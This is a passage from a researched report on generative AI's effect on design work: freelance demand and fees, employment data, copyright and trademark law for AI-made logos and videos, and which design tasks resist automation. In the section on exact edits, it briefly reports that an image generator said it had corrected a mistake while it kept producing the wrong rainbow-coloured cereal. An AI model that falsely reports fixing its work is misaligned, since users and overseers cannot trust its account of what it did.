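In the longest recent study of freelancers, *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 people on Upwork, with 2.26 million contracts, from January 2021 to March 2026. They measured demand and tested whether clients have changed how they choose between freelancers.

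The economists first built a model that predicts how many contracts each freelancer wins in a quarter. It uses four groups of information: how freelancers describe themselves, their education and work history, their ratings from past clients, and their hourly rate. They ran the model with every combination of the four groups and measured each group's importance as the average change in the prediction when they added it. Finally, they used a difference-in-differences method to compare work that language models can do with work that the models can't.

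Contracts fell by 7.0% in translation, the most exposed kind of work, relative to work with no exposure. The combined importance of descriptions, credentials and ratings fell by 7.8%, while that of price rose by 1.1%. In the last year of the study, the two falls were 9.6% and 10.1%, and the rise was 1.8%. Much of the fall in importance follows automatically from the fall in contracts, because the importance of all four factors has to add up to predicted demand. The rise for price is more informative because it went against that decline.

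Siddiq and Zhang also checked whether work moved to freelancers who charge less. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with hourly rates in the upper half won more contracts than those in the lower half. By the final year studied, this gap had shrunk by 7.9% more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work. The result passes the usual statistical test, but when they shuffled the exposure scores at random among categories, about 12% of the shuffles produced an effect at least as large, so the evidence is only suggestive.

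The study takes its exposure scores from earlier research on how many of an occupation's tasks a language model alone could do in half the time. Graphic and logo design score zero, as does audio production, so they are in the comparison group. Web design scores much higher. The study assumes that the effect grows in a straight line with exposure, which allows a rough estimate for each design category.

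| Upwork category | Exposure score | Implied fall in contracts, whole period | Implied fall, last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.800 | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Web and mobile design | 0.367 | 3.3% | 4.5% |
| Web development | 0.308 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| Video and animation | 0.139 | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| Motion graphics | 0.050 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Graphic design, logos and branding | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |

*The scores are from Siddiq and Zhang. The falls for design categories follow from their estimates and are relative to work with a score of zero.*

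The zero for logos comes from scores that exclude image generators, so it doesn't mean that demand for logos held up. If image generators did reduce demand for graphic design, demand in the comparison group fell too, and the study understates the losses elsewhere. Repeating the study with scores for image and video tools would be more informative about design.

The study doesn't measure changes in fees either, because it records each freelancer's posted rate only once, in March 2026, to rank them as cheap or expensive. But if clients care more about price and less about a freelancer's record, web design is moving towards the close competition in which clients receive most of the saving.

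### What clients pay per job and per hour

The most direct account of falling design fees comes from the bottom of the market. Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025, 11 of them in design and media. One former graphic designer said his community had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but people were now doing it for $1 to $3, a fall of 40% to 80%. He first blamed inexperienced sellers who underbid, then template websites such as Canva and AI. Another participant said AI takes at most 15 minutes to make a logo that used to take three to five days.

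A drop from $5 to $2 makes no difference to most business clients, who would pay hundreds of dollars for a professional logo. Only three of the 30 freelancers described price pressure directly. The 30 were recruited through personal networks, referrals and Facebook groups, so their accounts are better evidence of how AI can lower fees than of how often this happens.

Fees can also fall in a way that the simple theory of pass-through leaves out. A woman who works in search optimisation and social media told Hasan that clients sometimes offer less for a design or project and explain, "I can do this with AI, too." A believable threat to use AI is enough to lower the fee, even if the client couldn't carry it out. Designers who draw by hand and save no time can therefore lose income without any fall in their costs.

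In the Vollna figures that Huxiu cites, the median maximum hourly rate that clients offered expert freelancers for design and creative work was about $5 lower in 2025 than in 2024. The drop was the same in writing and in sales and marketing. For a designer on $60 an hour, $5 would be 8%. This is one of the few recent price figures that covers design separately, but it records what clients offered, and freelancers may have negotiated higher rates.

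In November 2026 OpenAI and Upwork published a joint study, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, which compares posts that involve AI with other posts. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) sets out the price results, which use data up to April:

| Measure | AI-related work compared with other work |
|---|---|
| Budget of fixed-price posts | About 52% higher |
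| Midpoint of posted hourly rates | 1.5% higher |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days of hourly contracts | About 41% more |

The researchers compared posts from the same month and the same subcategory of work, so AI jobs being more common in well-paid fields such as software doesn't fully explain the difference. The most likely explanation for the higher budgets is that the jobs are bigger. Working 41% more hours at a 1.5% higher hourly rate would raise the bill by 43%, fairly close to the 52% difference in budgets, though the hours and the budgets come from different contracts.

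These results don't show that AI raises or lowers design fees. They cover all kinds of freelance work, and they compare two sets of jobs from the same period instead of following one set over several years. A client who asks for an AI chatbot on a website is also ordering different work from a client who asks for a plain website.

An earlier Upwork report suggested a larger premium, with freelancers who worked on AI earning over 40% more per hour, according to Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025). The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because people who build AI systems tend to work in highly paid fields, and the later study adjusted for that difference in pay. The 1.5% figure is a more realistic guide for a designer who only starts using an image generator.

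Fees can also fall while hourly rates stay the same. In the worked example, the bill for the logo drops by 27% even though the designer still charges $60 an hour. If the rate also fell to $55, the logo would cost $880, a third less than before AI. Checking whether fees are falling this way would require total bills for comparable logos, which the platforms' published figures don't include.

The supply of freelancers is also growing, which should push fees down whatever AI does to costs. In July, Upwork (2026) reported from a survey of 2,400 people that the share of skilled US knowledge workers who freelance had risen from 28% to 38% in a year. Such a large increase is surprising, and Upwork benefits if people think freelancing is booming. On Freelancer, another platform, AI projects attracted 1.88 times as many bids as ordinary ones in 2025, according to Huxiu. Designers who learn AI tools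 to escape competition may therefore face just as much of it for AI projects.

### Salaries, vacancies and official statistics

Many designers are employees, and government statistics cover them better than they cover freelancers. Wilkins (2026), in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, reports journalist Joseph Politano's analysis of US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. Creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, almost 50,000 of them in the last year. Graphic design and other digital arts were among the hardest hit. Politano found comparable losses only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008.

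The losses began around when ChatGPT appeared, but the timing alone doesn't show that AI caused them. The total includes publishing, broadcasting and film, which had other problems, and the article's evidence is much weaker than its headline suggests.

LinkedIn and the AI & the Future of Work Unit's *Entry-level hiring in the UK* found that entry-level hiring of graphic designers fell by 28% in the year to April 2026, twice the 14% fall in all UK hiring. Entry-level hiring fell about as much for accountants (29%) and software engineers (27%). Image generators can't explain the fall for accountants, so the cause may be something that affects office work in general. That could still be AI, since language models can do parts of all three jobs, or it could be that companies cut junior office staff first when business is weak.

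Adobe is more optimistic, reporting that US job postings for creative professionals rose by 8% between September 2025 and April 2026. But the data source changed between the two counts, which may explain some or all of the increase. Employers also advertise more in some months than in others, so comparing September with April would be unreliable even with a single source. "Creative professionals" also includes people who aren't designers. The 8% is weak evidence of a recovery and doesn't cancel the British figures, which measure people hired rather than jobs advertised.

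Even accurate data on design jobs and wages would not show what clients pay. Fees can fall while wages stay the same. Suppose a studio pays a designer $60,000 a year to complete 50 projects, and AI raises that to 75. The labour cost per project falls from $1,200 to $800, so the studio can lower its fee by up to $400 per project without cutting the designer's salary.

The best measure of design fees would be a price index with a fixed specification. Every quarter, a statistics office would ask the same studios what they charge for, say, a one-colour logo with three concepts, two revision rounds and a vector file. The index wouldn't move just because small jobs became rarer or more common. Yans Media and Blasco came close when they sent many studios the same brief for an explainer video. If either repeated the exercise in 2027 with the same brief and studios, the result would tell us more about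 video fees than any of the employment figures.

### Clients who no longer hire anyone

When a client makes a poster with AI instead of hiring a designer, the client pays no fee, and average fees leave the job out rather than counting it as zero. Barchart's *UPWK Q1 Deep Dive* reports that, according to Upwork's managers, clients increasingly do simple tasks with AI tools instead of posting contracts under $500. One graphic and web designer told Hasan that images and content ideas are now normally available for free.

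OpenAI's own usage data suggest that many people now do tasks outside their occupation. *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 messages from US users of ChatGPT. Of the messages about occupation-specific tasks, 43.5% concerned an occupation other than the user's own. One example is a marketer who repairs a website instead of waiting for a developer. OpenAI doesn't report a separate share for design, and the messages don't show whether the work was finished.

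Company accounts are better evidence of lost fees because they record both what a firm stops buying and what it buys instead. *AI's first substitution*, from the business payments company Ramp, describes Ryan Stevens's study of firms' spending on Upwork and Fiverr and on OpenAI and Anthropic from 2021 to 2025. Ramp argues that freelancers are the first workers to be replaced because firms can stop hiring them at almost no cost. It lists logo design among the tasks that need little knowledge of the company, which may be true of a logo for a charity run but not of a lasting brand identity.

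Clients who do without a designer spend their own time instead. Suppose a café owner wants a poster that would take a designer two hours and cost $120. If the owner makes it with AI in an hour and a half and values that time at $40 an hour, the poster costs $60, half the designer's fee. If it takes three hours, the owner's time is worth $120 and there is no saving. The owner may still prefer to make it, since they can put it in the window the same evening and don't have to wait for a designer.

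Some home-made designs also replace no paid work. A café that designs its own menu, for example, might otherwise have written it on a blackboard. Free and nearly free tools have probably increased the amount of design by much more than they have reduced the number of designers' contracts. Clients benefit from this increase, but surveys of fees cannot measure that benefit.

Other clients start the work themselves with AI and then hire someone. A graphic designer in Hasan's study said many clients now send her an AI-generated idea as the brief, which she then has to redo. Huxiu reports that Upwork posts seeking people to repair or finish AI output rose 70% in a year, and that such posts in design and creative work reached 7.9 times their 2023 level. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, relays a Guardian report of a similar increase, along with freelancers'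 complaints that clients offer too little for the work.

The client thinks the logo is nearly finished, but the designer thinks it still needs redrawing. Redrawing cost $240 in the worked project, a quarter of the $960 for the complete job with AI. If redrawing jobs replaced complete ones, a platform's records would seem to show a 75% fall in the average logo fee. A client who has already chosen a good idea does save money, but partly by doing some of the work themselves.

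## Who owns an AI-made design, and who answers for it?

A cheaper logo is a poor bargain if a rival can copy it freely, or if the client has to drop it because it looks like someone else's. As of late 2026, a logo made from prompts alone usually has no copyright in the United States and probably none in the EU, but a company can still register it as a trademark. Websites and videos normally involve more human choices, so they are easier to protect.

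### Copyright and trademark

Copyright lets the author of a drawing, text or film decide who may copy it. The right arises as soon as the author makes the work, and it applies whatever the copier's purpose. A trademark is a sign, such as a name or logo, that customers use to recognise a seller. Its owner can stop other businesses from using a similar sign for similar goods or services if that might confuse customers.

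To register a trademark, a company has to show that the sign distinguishes its goods from other people's. It doesn't have to name an author, so an AI-made logo can qualify on the same terms as a hand-drawn one. If the physiotherapy clinic registers a generated logo for its treatments, it can act against another physiotherapist who adopts a lookalike. It probably can't act against a company that prints the drawing on cushions, though it could stop both if it held copyright in the logo.

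Losing copyright matters less for a plain logo. The US Copyright Office doesn't register names, short phrases, familiar symbols or simple variations in lettering, whoever designed them, so a company whose logo is its name in a well-chosen typeface loses almost nothing by using AI. The loss is much greater for a company with a detailed mascot, because it may want to control stickers, toys and cartoons of the character.

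### What counts as human authorship in the US

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture that his software had made on its own. The Copyright Office refused, an appeals court agreed, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The Supreme Court could still consider the human authorship requirement in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026). Thaler's case doesn't establish how much human work a design needs to qualify for copyright.

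The main guidance on who owns an AI-made design is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), which concluded that prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to be its authors. Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself. In the Office's view, a prompt conveys ideas and the generator largely determines how to express them.

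The U.S. Copyright Office prompted Google's Gemini for an image of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading a newspaper. The image showed a breed and pose that the prompt hadn't specified, lacked the detailed wood it had requested, and included a human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt later produced a very different cat. The Office therefore compares repeated prompting to re-rolling dice, and doesn't count the time spent on it toward authorship. The user's claim to copyright is weaker still when the software rewrites the prompt, as Qwen's does.

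A court in Colorado may decide whether the Office is right. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* reports that Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make a Midjourney picture that won first place at the state fair, and sued when the Office refused to register it. In January the government asked the court to rule in its favour, and the case was still pending in late May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). The Office has left room for a different answer if tools give users more control. Generators have become better at following instructions since its report, but they still make many visual choices that users did not specify.

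A designer who starts with a drawing has a stronger claim. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses by hand and used a generator to make it look realistic. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the result, but only for the parts of the drawing that were still visible, such as the outline of the mask and the placement of the leaves. The registration didn't cover the lighting or the realistic lips. The Office refused to register a photograph that software had redone in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, because the photographer's own work wasn't clearly visible in the result.

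Designers can also earn copyright by changing or arranging what the generator produces. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Has the Copyright Office become more receptive to AI generated works* (2025) calls the page on this perhaps the most important in the Office's report. That page describes Midjourney's tool for regenerating only a selected part of a picture, which can give the user control over individual elements. Whether the changes are creative enough depends on the case.

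Under this rule, videos and websites are easier to protect than logos. The Office generally refuses to protect an arrangement of only two or three elements, and many logos are just a symbol next to a name. An explainer video with 12 shots, a script and a soundtrack involves far more choices. The video can have copyright as a whole even if its generated backgrounds don't, so a competitor might be free to reuse a background but not to copy the whole video.

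The designer has to redraw the logo as a vector file anyway, but this helps only if the designer changes the drawing, because an exact tracing adds little new.

### Britain, the EU and China

British law looks more generous, but no court has settled whether a work with no human author qualifies for protection. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) explains that such a work can have 50 years of protection, and that its legal author will usually be the person who typed the prompt. But the work must also be original, and courts now define originality by a person's creative choices. It is unclear how a work with no human author could pass that test.

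The government wants to abolish this protection but has set no timetable, according to Stephenson Harwood's *UK government publishes report and impact assessment on copyright*. Works that a person creates with AI's help would keep ordinary copyright. Generated videos would keep the separate protection that British law gives film producers, which doesn't depend on creativity. A British company may therefore have stronger rights in a generated explainer video than in a generated logo.

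In the EU, the case closest to a freelance designer's work is the Munich District Court's *On the copyright protection of products created using generative artificial intelligence* (2026). A man used AI to make three logos for his website, and an acquaintance copied them onto another site. The court found that none of the logos had copyright protection.

One logo came from a two-line prompt. Another came from a prompt of about 1,700 characters, but much of it described the design in general terms, such as modern, minimal and original. It also let the generator choose between waves, rays and circles. The court thought this was no different from a written order to a human designer. For the third logo, a handshake with a bell, the man picked one of four suggestions and then requested changes, such as a different skin colour and more delicate hands. The court considered these minor corrections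 to a drawing the AI had shaped.

The Munich District Court did accept that a prompted picture could be protected by copyright if the user's creative choices dominate the result. The user has to prove this, and the man had to pay the costs of the case. The ruling came from a local court. Potter Clarkson's *A German court rules that AI-generated designs do not benefit from copyright* calls it a logical application of EU law but questions whether we can yet assume other courts will follow it.

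Chinese courts have been more willing to protect such pictures. The UK Government describes one case in which the user won because his prompts had determined certain details of the image. In another, a user who had also edited the picture with ordinary software received compensation from two businesses that used it. A company that sells in several countries could therefore own the copyright in its logo in only some of them.

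Under the British rule, if a freelancer types the prompts, any copyright probably belongs first to the freelancer, so the client needs a written transfer. The transfer can't include rights that don't exist, so a client who wants exclusive rights should also ask which parts a person drew.

### When the design looks like someone else's

A designer who has never seen an earlier drawing can answer a copyright claim by arguing that any likeness is coincidental rather than copied. This defence is weaker if the generator was trained on the drawing, and the designer usually can't find out whether it was. It doesn't work against a trademark claim, because a sign can confuse customers even if nobody copied it.

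Most major lawsuits are against the companies that make the generators. Artists brought the first class action in January 2023, and the defendants are now Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the judge has moved the next major hearing to September 2027 and has not set a trial date.

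Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney over pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Bart Simpson, according to Сизов's *Midjourney* (2026). Midjourney argues that training on copyrighted pictures is fair use, an exception in US law that allows some copying without permission. A court order of 29 September requires the company to give the studios' lawyers all the training data for versions 4 to 8 of its image model and for its video model (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*, 2026).

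Midjourney has asked the judge in that case to dismiss the claim that it contributed to infringement, relying on a March decision in which the Supreme Court limited the liability of internet providers. The studios reply that the decision doesn't protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports. The motion was still pending in October. If the judge grants it, rights holders will have more reason to pursue the people who use Midjourney's pictures.

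In Britain, the picture agency Getty Images lost most of its case against Stability AI in November 2025. The High Court found that Stability's Stable Diffusion model didn't contain copies of Getty's photographs, according to the law firm CMS. Getty won only on a few old outputs that reproduced its watermarks. It took its copyright claim to the Court of Appeal this November (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*).

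These cases could make generators more expensive or force some off the market. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that in September a US appeals court upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence for training a legal research service on Thomson Reuters' material, so the makers of image generators can't count on winning. But a judgment about training wouldn't by itself make a finished logo unlawful, and the client's own risk depends mainly on what the logo looks like.

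The publisher Hachette faced that risk as a buyer of artwork. A freelance artist claimed that it had used AI to make book covers based on his work. In July a New York judge dismissed the claims for now, because the artist hadn't shown that the covers were substantially similar to his art (Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*). Hachette still needed lawyers to get that result, and for a small firm the legal bill could be many times the price of the design.

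### Indemnities and labels

Several tool makers, including Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, offer some business customers an indemnity, a promise to defend them and pay the damages if someone sues over the output. Free and personal accounts usually don't qualify. The promise normally doesn't apply if the customer switched off the safety filters or asked for something they should have known was infringing.

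The exclusions weaken the protection for logos. Google's and OpenAI's business terms have both excluded trademark claims that arise from the customer's use of the output in trade, which is how logos are normally used. OpenAI's have also excluded output that the customer modified, so a designer who changes a generated symbol to gain copyright may lose the indemnity. The indemnity covers the account holder, so a client who hires a freelancer needs a separate one from the freelancer, who may not have the money to honour it.

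Some companies, such as Adobe, train their generators largely on pictures they have licensed. This reduces the risk of a dispute over training, but these generators can still draw something that happens to resemble a registered trademark.

Labelling rules mostly affect realistic pictures and video. The EU's AI Act requires generators to mark their output in a way that software can detect and businesses to disclose deepfakes. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date, although the European Commission proposed giving existing tools more time to add the marks. China has required visible and hidden labels on many kinds of AI-made content since September 2025. Since June, New York has required advertisers to disclose AI-made people who look like human actors. Britain prefers industry-led labelling standards to immediate legislation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking*.

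A flat logo or a cartoon explainer will rarely count as a deepfake, but a realistic picture of a treatment room that doesn't exist might. Adding a label takes minutes, but some clients won't want one on their advertisement and will pay for a real actor instead, which costs more.

### What the legal work adds to a job

A company should check the trademark registers before it adopts any logo, whether or not AI drew it. The registration fee is also the same either way, starting at $350 in the US for each class of goods or services. Since these steps are the same with or without AI, only the extra work that AI causes reduces the saving from using it.

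That work includes keeping sketches, prompts and dated versions to show what a person contributed. US applicants need these records because they must disclose any significant AI-made material and describe the human author's part. The designer should also run the final candidates through an image search for close matches. The next table uses the savings from the earlier examples. The hours and the lawyer's fee are assumptions, and labour is priced at $60 an hour for freelancers and $100 for the agency.

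| Job | Saved by AI | Extra legal work | Its cost | Saving left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance logo | $360 | 0.5 hours of records, 1 hour of image searches | $90 | $270 |
| Clinic website | $926 | 0.5 hours of records, 0.5 hours checking pictures | $60 | $866 |
| Explainer from generated clips | $2,470 | 1 hour of records, 1 hour checking shots | $120 | $2,350 |
| Large brand identity | $1,500 | 5 hours of records and searches, $1,500 for a lawyer | $2,000 | −$500 |

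The explainer keeps 95% of its saving because a designer can quickly check the 12 shots for familiar characters and stray watermarks. The logo keeps only 75%, or $270, and one hour with a lawyer at $400 would turn that into a loss. The extra checks also take up about a quarter of the 0.75 working days that AI saved on the logo. Registering a trademark takes months, but the company can use the logo in the meantime.

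The agency can avoid most of the extra cost on the brand identity by using the generator only to explore directions, then drawing the final symbol from its own sketch. If this uses up five of the 15 hours AI saved, the agency still saves $1,000 and can show that a person drew the logo. Some clients ban AI from final work altogether.

Drawing by hand is most worthwhile for a mascot that a company wants to license, or for a logo that will appear on packaging in many countries. Replacing either after a dispute would cost far more than the generator saved. For the charity run, an image search and a quick check of the trademark register are enough. The charity would lose about $2 worth of pictures if someone copied its logo after the race.

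## Which parts of design work resist automation?

A company that wants secure copyright in its logo still has a reason to pay someone to draw it. Other parts of design work also resist automation, some for longer than others. Software still makes mistakes with exact edits and large sets of matching pieces, but it is improving quickly. It also lacks information that only the client has, and a better model won't automatically get that information. Some clients want a person to do the work even when software could do it.

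| Why a person still does it | Examples | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
| The software does it badly | Exact edits, consistent sets, checking its own work | Better models and editing tools |
| The software lacks information | What the client means, office politics, what failed before | A client who records and shares it |
| The buyer wants a person | Trust, responsibility, a distinctive look | New habits, contracts or prices |

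### Where designers already use AI

In April 2026 Adobe surveyed 1,433 creative professionals, hobbyists and online creators in the US and UK. Their answers varied widely by task.

| Task | Who answered (US) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | Creative professionals | 81.7% rated AI as highly capable |
| Removing distracting backgrounds | Photo professionals | 57.6% make substantial use of AI |
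| Combining several pictures | Photo professionals | 50.0% make substantial use of AI |
| Visual effects | Video creators | 48.6% make substantial use of AI |
| Reviews with collaborators | Creative professionals | 24.1% use AI |
| Filming | Video professionals | 13.3% use AI |
| Setting up cameras and lights | Video professionals | 8.3% make substantial use of AI |

The brainstorming figure is an opinion about the software, while the others are about how people use it. Low use doesn't prove that AI can't do a task. Software can't move a lamp across a studio, but it could easily summarise a client's comments, which many designers may prefer to discuss in person.

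Adobe sells AI tools to designers, so it benefits if people believe that the tools work and that designers remain necessary. It didn't tell respondents that it was behind the survey, which makes flattering answers less likely.

### Exact edits and matching sets

*Creative Expertise and Generative AI in Visual Design Practice* (Matthews, Nairn and colleagues, 2026) shows the difficulty of exact edits most clearly. Five design academics with industry experience had ten days to create a brand for an imaginary breakfast cereal made from a Scandinavian grain. They had to produce a name, a logo, packaging, posters and a short advertisement, trying AI first at every stage.

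One participant wanted plain, grain-coloured cereal loops. The software kept producing rainbow-coloured ones, even after replying that it had corrected the mistake. Another couldn't get the "J" in a logo to stop covering the tagline. A third spent over 15 minutes trying to add a simple halo, then accepted a worse result. Corrections often damaged something that had been right, so participants generated the parts separately and assembled them by hand in Photoshop or Illustrator.

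The researchers call this work stabilisation, the effort of keeping earlier decisions intact while the software changes something else. It is a useful name for work included under corrections and checking in the worked projects. But the study had only five participants, who were studying themselves, and the AI-first rule made them struggle with edits that a working designer would have done by hand in a minute. They also used tools such as DALL·E and Veo 3, which newer models have since surpassed.

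Consistency is harder across a set of designs than in a single one, because every piece has to be right. Suppose each piece has five requirements, such as the correct logo and colours, and the software's errors are independent:

Chance that everything is right = (chance per requirement) ^ (number of requirements)

| Chance of meeting each requirement | One piece (5 requirements) | Set of 20 pieces (100 requirements) |
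|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% |

A client would hardly notice an improvement in reliability from 98% to 99.9% on one poster, but the full set would go from nearly always needing repair to usually not needing it. Work that resists automation for technical reasons can therefore become automatable quite suddenly, which may help explain why the best automation rate on freelance projects more than doubled within two months this autumn.

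Agents that produce whole sets of designs already exist. For *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026), twelve designers compared sets from different AI systems on 185 tasks, without knowing which system had made them, and chose the one they would hand to a client. They preferred the paper's new system to OpenAI's Codex 70% of the time when both used the same language model. The designers didn't compare the sets with human work, so even the preferred sets may still have needed repairs.

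*AUV-Bench* (2026) tested how well models judge and improve the look of app and web pages. Some models won almost 80% of their comparisons with other models, yet the leading models' designs scored only 2.78 to 3.18 out of 5 on a scale matched to human ratings. The models' ratings of designs agreed moderately with those of professional designers. But a model that correctly identified a fault couldn't reliably fix it, so an agent that checks its own work may detect that a page looks crowded and still fail to correct it.

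### What only the client knows

In the cereal study, the software misinterpreted "Zero" in the grain's name as zero calories and wrote text that broke New Zealand's health regulations. A participant spotted the mistake. One more sentence in the brief might have prevented it, but people writing briefs can't easily predict which clarifications to include.

Clients who use AI to write the brief can make this problem worse. Daniel Hinde, founder of the London agency Greatergood Brands, told the design magazine Creative Bloq that almost 90% of the briefs he now gets from startups are impersonal and ask for about ten times as much work as the company needs. A one-person business might request packaging, a retail strategy and a content plan. Hinde used to take a chance on founders with small budgets if he liked their idea. He now quotes them the same price as a global company or doesn't reply. The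 90% figure is his impression from one agency, but his account suggests that a founder who saves an hour on the brief could lose a discount worth far more.

The IPA, a British trade body for advertising agencies, quotes an industry professional, von Weiler, who argues that AI lacks the intuition to keep asking why until it understands an audience. This seems a weak reason to expect design work to keep resisting automation, because anyone can tell a chatbot to ask "why?" five times. Getting the client to answer fully and honestly is harder.

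Suppose one of the physiotherapy clinic's two owners drew the old logo, and the other dislikes it. Neither will put that in a brief, but a designer might notice it in a meeting and avoid proposing a logo that seems to favor one of them. An AI agent with access to the clinic's emails and past projects could also learn some of this, but the owners may not want to give it that access, and some of it may not be written down.

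This advantage mostly belongs to designers who know the client well. A freelancer who gets a one-page brief from a stranger on Upwork has little more information than an agent would. Clients can also remove much of the advantage by keeping a record of what they tried, who objected and why.

### Clients who want a person

Some companies allow AI in early drafts but restrict it in the finished work. An art director told Adobe that her team can't use AI to generate people in final advertisements, though it may use AI for storyboards and mock-ups. Another said her company accepts AI in final work only if the developer trained the model ethically. Adobe promotes its own generator as trained on licensed material, so it benefits from the second policy. The interviews don't show how common either rule is.

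The effect of a ban on AI in finished work depends on the product. In the worked logo example, AI saved time mainly on sketches, and the designer redrew the final version by hand anyway, so a ban would barely reduce the 27% saving. In the project with generated video clips, most of the saving came from using AI to make the finished pictures. If the company allowed AI only for the script, storyboard and style frames, the saving would fall from 42 hours to 4, or from 38% of the work to about 4%.

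Clients who restrict AI in this way still expect early work faster. A film director told Adobe that pitches are now due within two or three days. In the IPA's *The new agency-client contract*, agency leaders say work that used to take weeks now takes days or hours. A client can therefore forbid AI in the final advertisement but set a pitch deadline that is hard to meet without it.

Adobe's interviewees said that some clients now make their own social media posts and accept what one called "AI mid", or adequate but unremarkable work. They reported steadier demand for commercial advertisements and other important work that customers see. Clients therefore seem to prefer a human designer most when a mistake would be expensive or embarrassing, and when they need someone who can take legal responsibility.

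It is hard to predict how long clients' preference for human design will last, because it doesn't depend only on quality. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) cites research which found that people pay less for AI-assisted work of the same quality because they think it took less effort. Clients might stop valuing AI-assisted work less as it becomes ordinary. They might also pay extra for human design, as some shoppers do for handmade furniture, but most could still choose the cheaper version.

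### Seventy-three websites, about a dozen designs

If everyone uses the same few tools, their designs may become more alike. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues in which people came up with visual ideas with the help of the image generator Midjourney, Google image search or nothing. Those who used Midjourney produced less varied and less original designs, and often copied elements from the generated pictures.

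*One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026) studied websites that graduate students had made for 73 real businesses. The course strongly recommended Lovable, a tool that builds websites from written requests. Part of the grade was for an original design that avoided a generic AI look.

The researchers used an image-recognition model to measure how similar each pair of home pages looked. They then calculated how many completely different designs would contain the same amount of variety:

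Effective number of designs = 1 ÷ average squared similarity

The average covers every pairing, including each site with itself, so the effective number would be 1 if all 73 sites looked identical and 73 if they had nothing in common. It was 12. By a related measure, the businesses themselves were about as varied as 21.6 equally common types.

The most common layout, a large banner above a grid of cards, appeared on 21 sites, including those of a barber and two IT firms. Half the sites used the typeface Inter for their main text. The students didn't seem to notice the similarity, and those with more typical sites were about as satisfied as those with unusual ones. In nine recorded work sessions, only 3.4% of the students' spoken judgments concerned originality, according to a preliminary analysis by AI.

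The study doesn't show how much of the sameness came from AI. The students weren't professional designers, they had the same teacher, and the researchers had no comparison group of hand-built sites. Boussioux and colleagues cite research by Goree and colleagues, who found that websites had grown more alike since 2007, partly because developers used the same code libraries. A small firm that would otherwise have used a popular template may lose no originality by using AI.

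*Design Theater* (2026) describes another reason people may overlook how similar generated designs are. Tools that generate app and web pages can present similar designs with explanations that make each one sound tailored to the user. A client who reads that the pale background "reflects the clinic's calm values" may not realise that a dentist across the road got the same background.

Some of the sameness should be fairly easy to reduce. Shin, Lee and Gao (2026), in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, recommend "productive friction", slowing users down enough that they question the tool's first suggestion. *FocusGen* (2026) generates pictures from the viewpoints of invented people with different backgrounds and tastes, which produced a more varied set. One creative director interviewed by Adobe gives the client's brief to an AI tool after her team has brainstormed, and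 the team starts again if any of the tool's ideas match theirs.

### When a distinctive design is worth paying for

Unusual designs are not always better for business. Boussioux and colleagues cite studies by Landwehr and colleagues in which people preferred typical designs at first but came to prefer unusual ones after seeing them repeatedly. A patient may visit a clinic's website once, to book an appointment, so a conventional page could serve it well. A logo or a cereal box has to stand out from its competitors and stay appealing for years, so the extra work on an original idea is easier to justify.

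Creative Boom's *D&AD has a stark message for creatives* reports that researchers for D&AD, a British non-profit that runs design and advertising awards, asked an AI model for "ketchup" and nearly always got Heinz. This is a risk for a new ketchup brand, because the easiest image to generate would promote its biggest competitor.

*DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared award-winning designs with images from six generators. The generators were given 403 briefs based on the winning designs, which left the look open. An AI judge scored every picture without information about its source. All six generators scored lower than the award winners for originality, but one, ArtArk, scored higher overall because the judge also considered composition, finish and other qualities.

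That result needs some caution because ArtArk appears to be the researchers' own model, they relied on a single AI judge, and most clients don't need an award-winning design. Still, even ArtArk, the model the researchers had most reason to favour, showed the weakness in originality.

D&AD's own awards provide similar evidence. Creative Bloq's *Replacing creative jobs with AI could have a hidden cost* reports that 56.2% of this year's entries that declared any use of AI had used generative AI, compared with 44.7% of the winners that declared AI use. But the entries came from different categories and budgets, so generative AI may not have caused the difference.

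If similar designs become more common, a distinctive one should be worth more to companies in crowded markets. But none of these studies measured whether clients pay more for it, and many businesses compete on location or price instead of appearance.

### Is good taste safe from automation?

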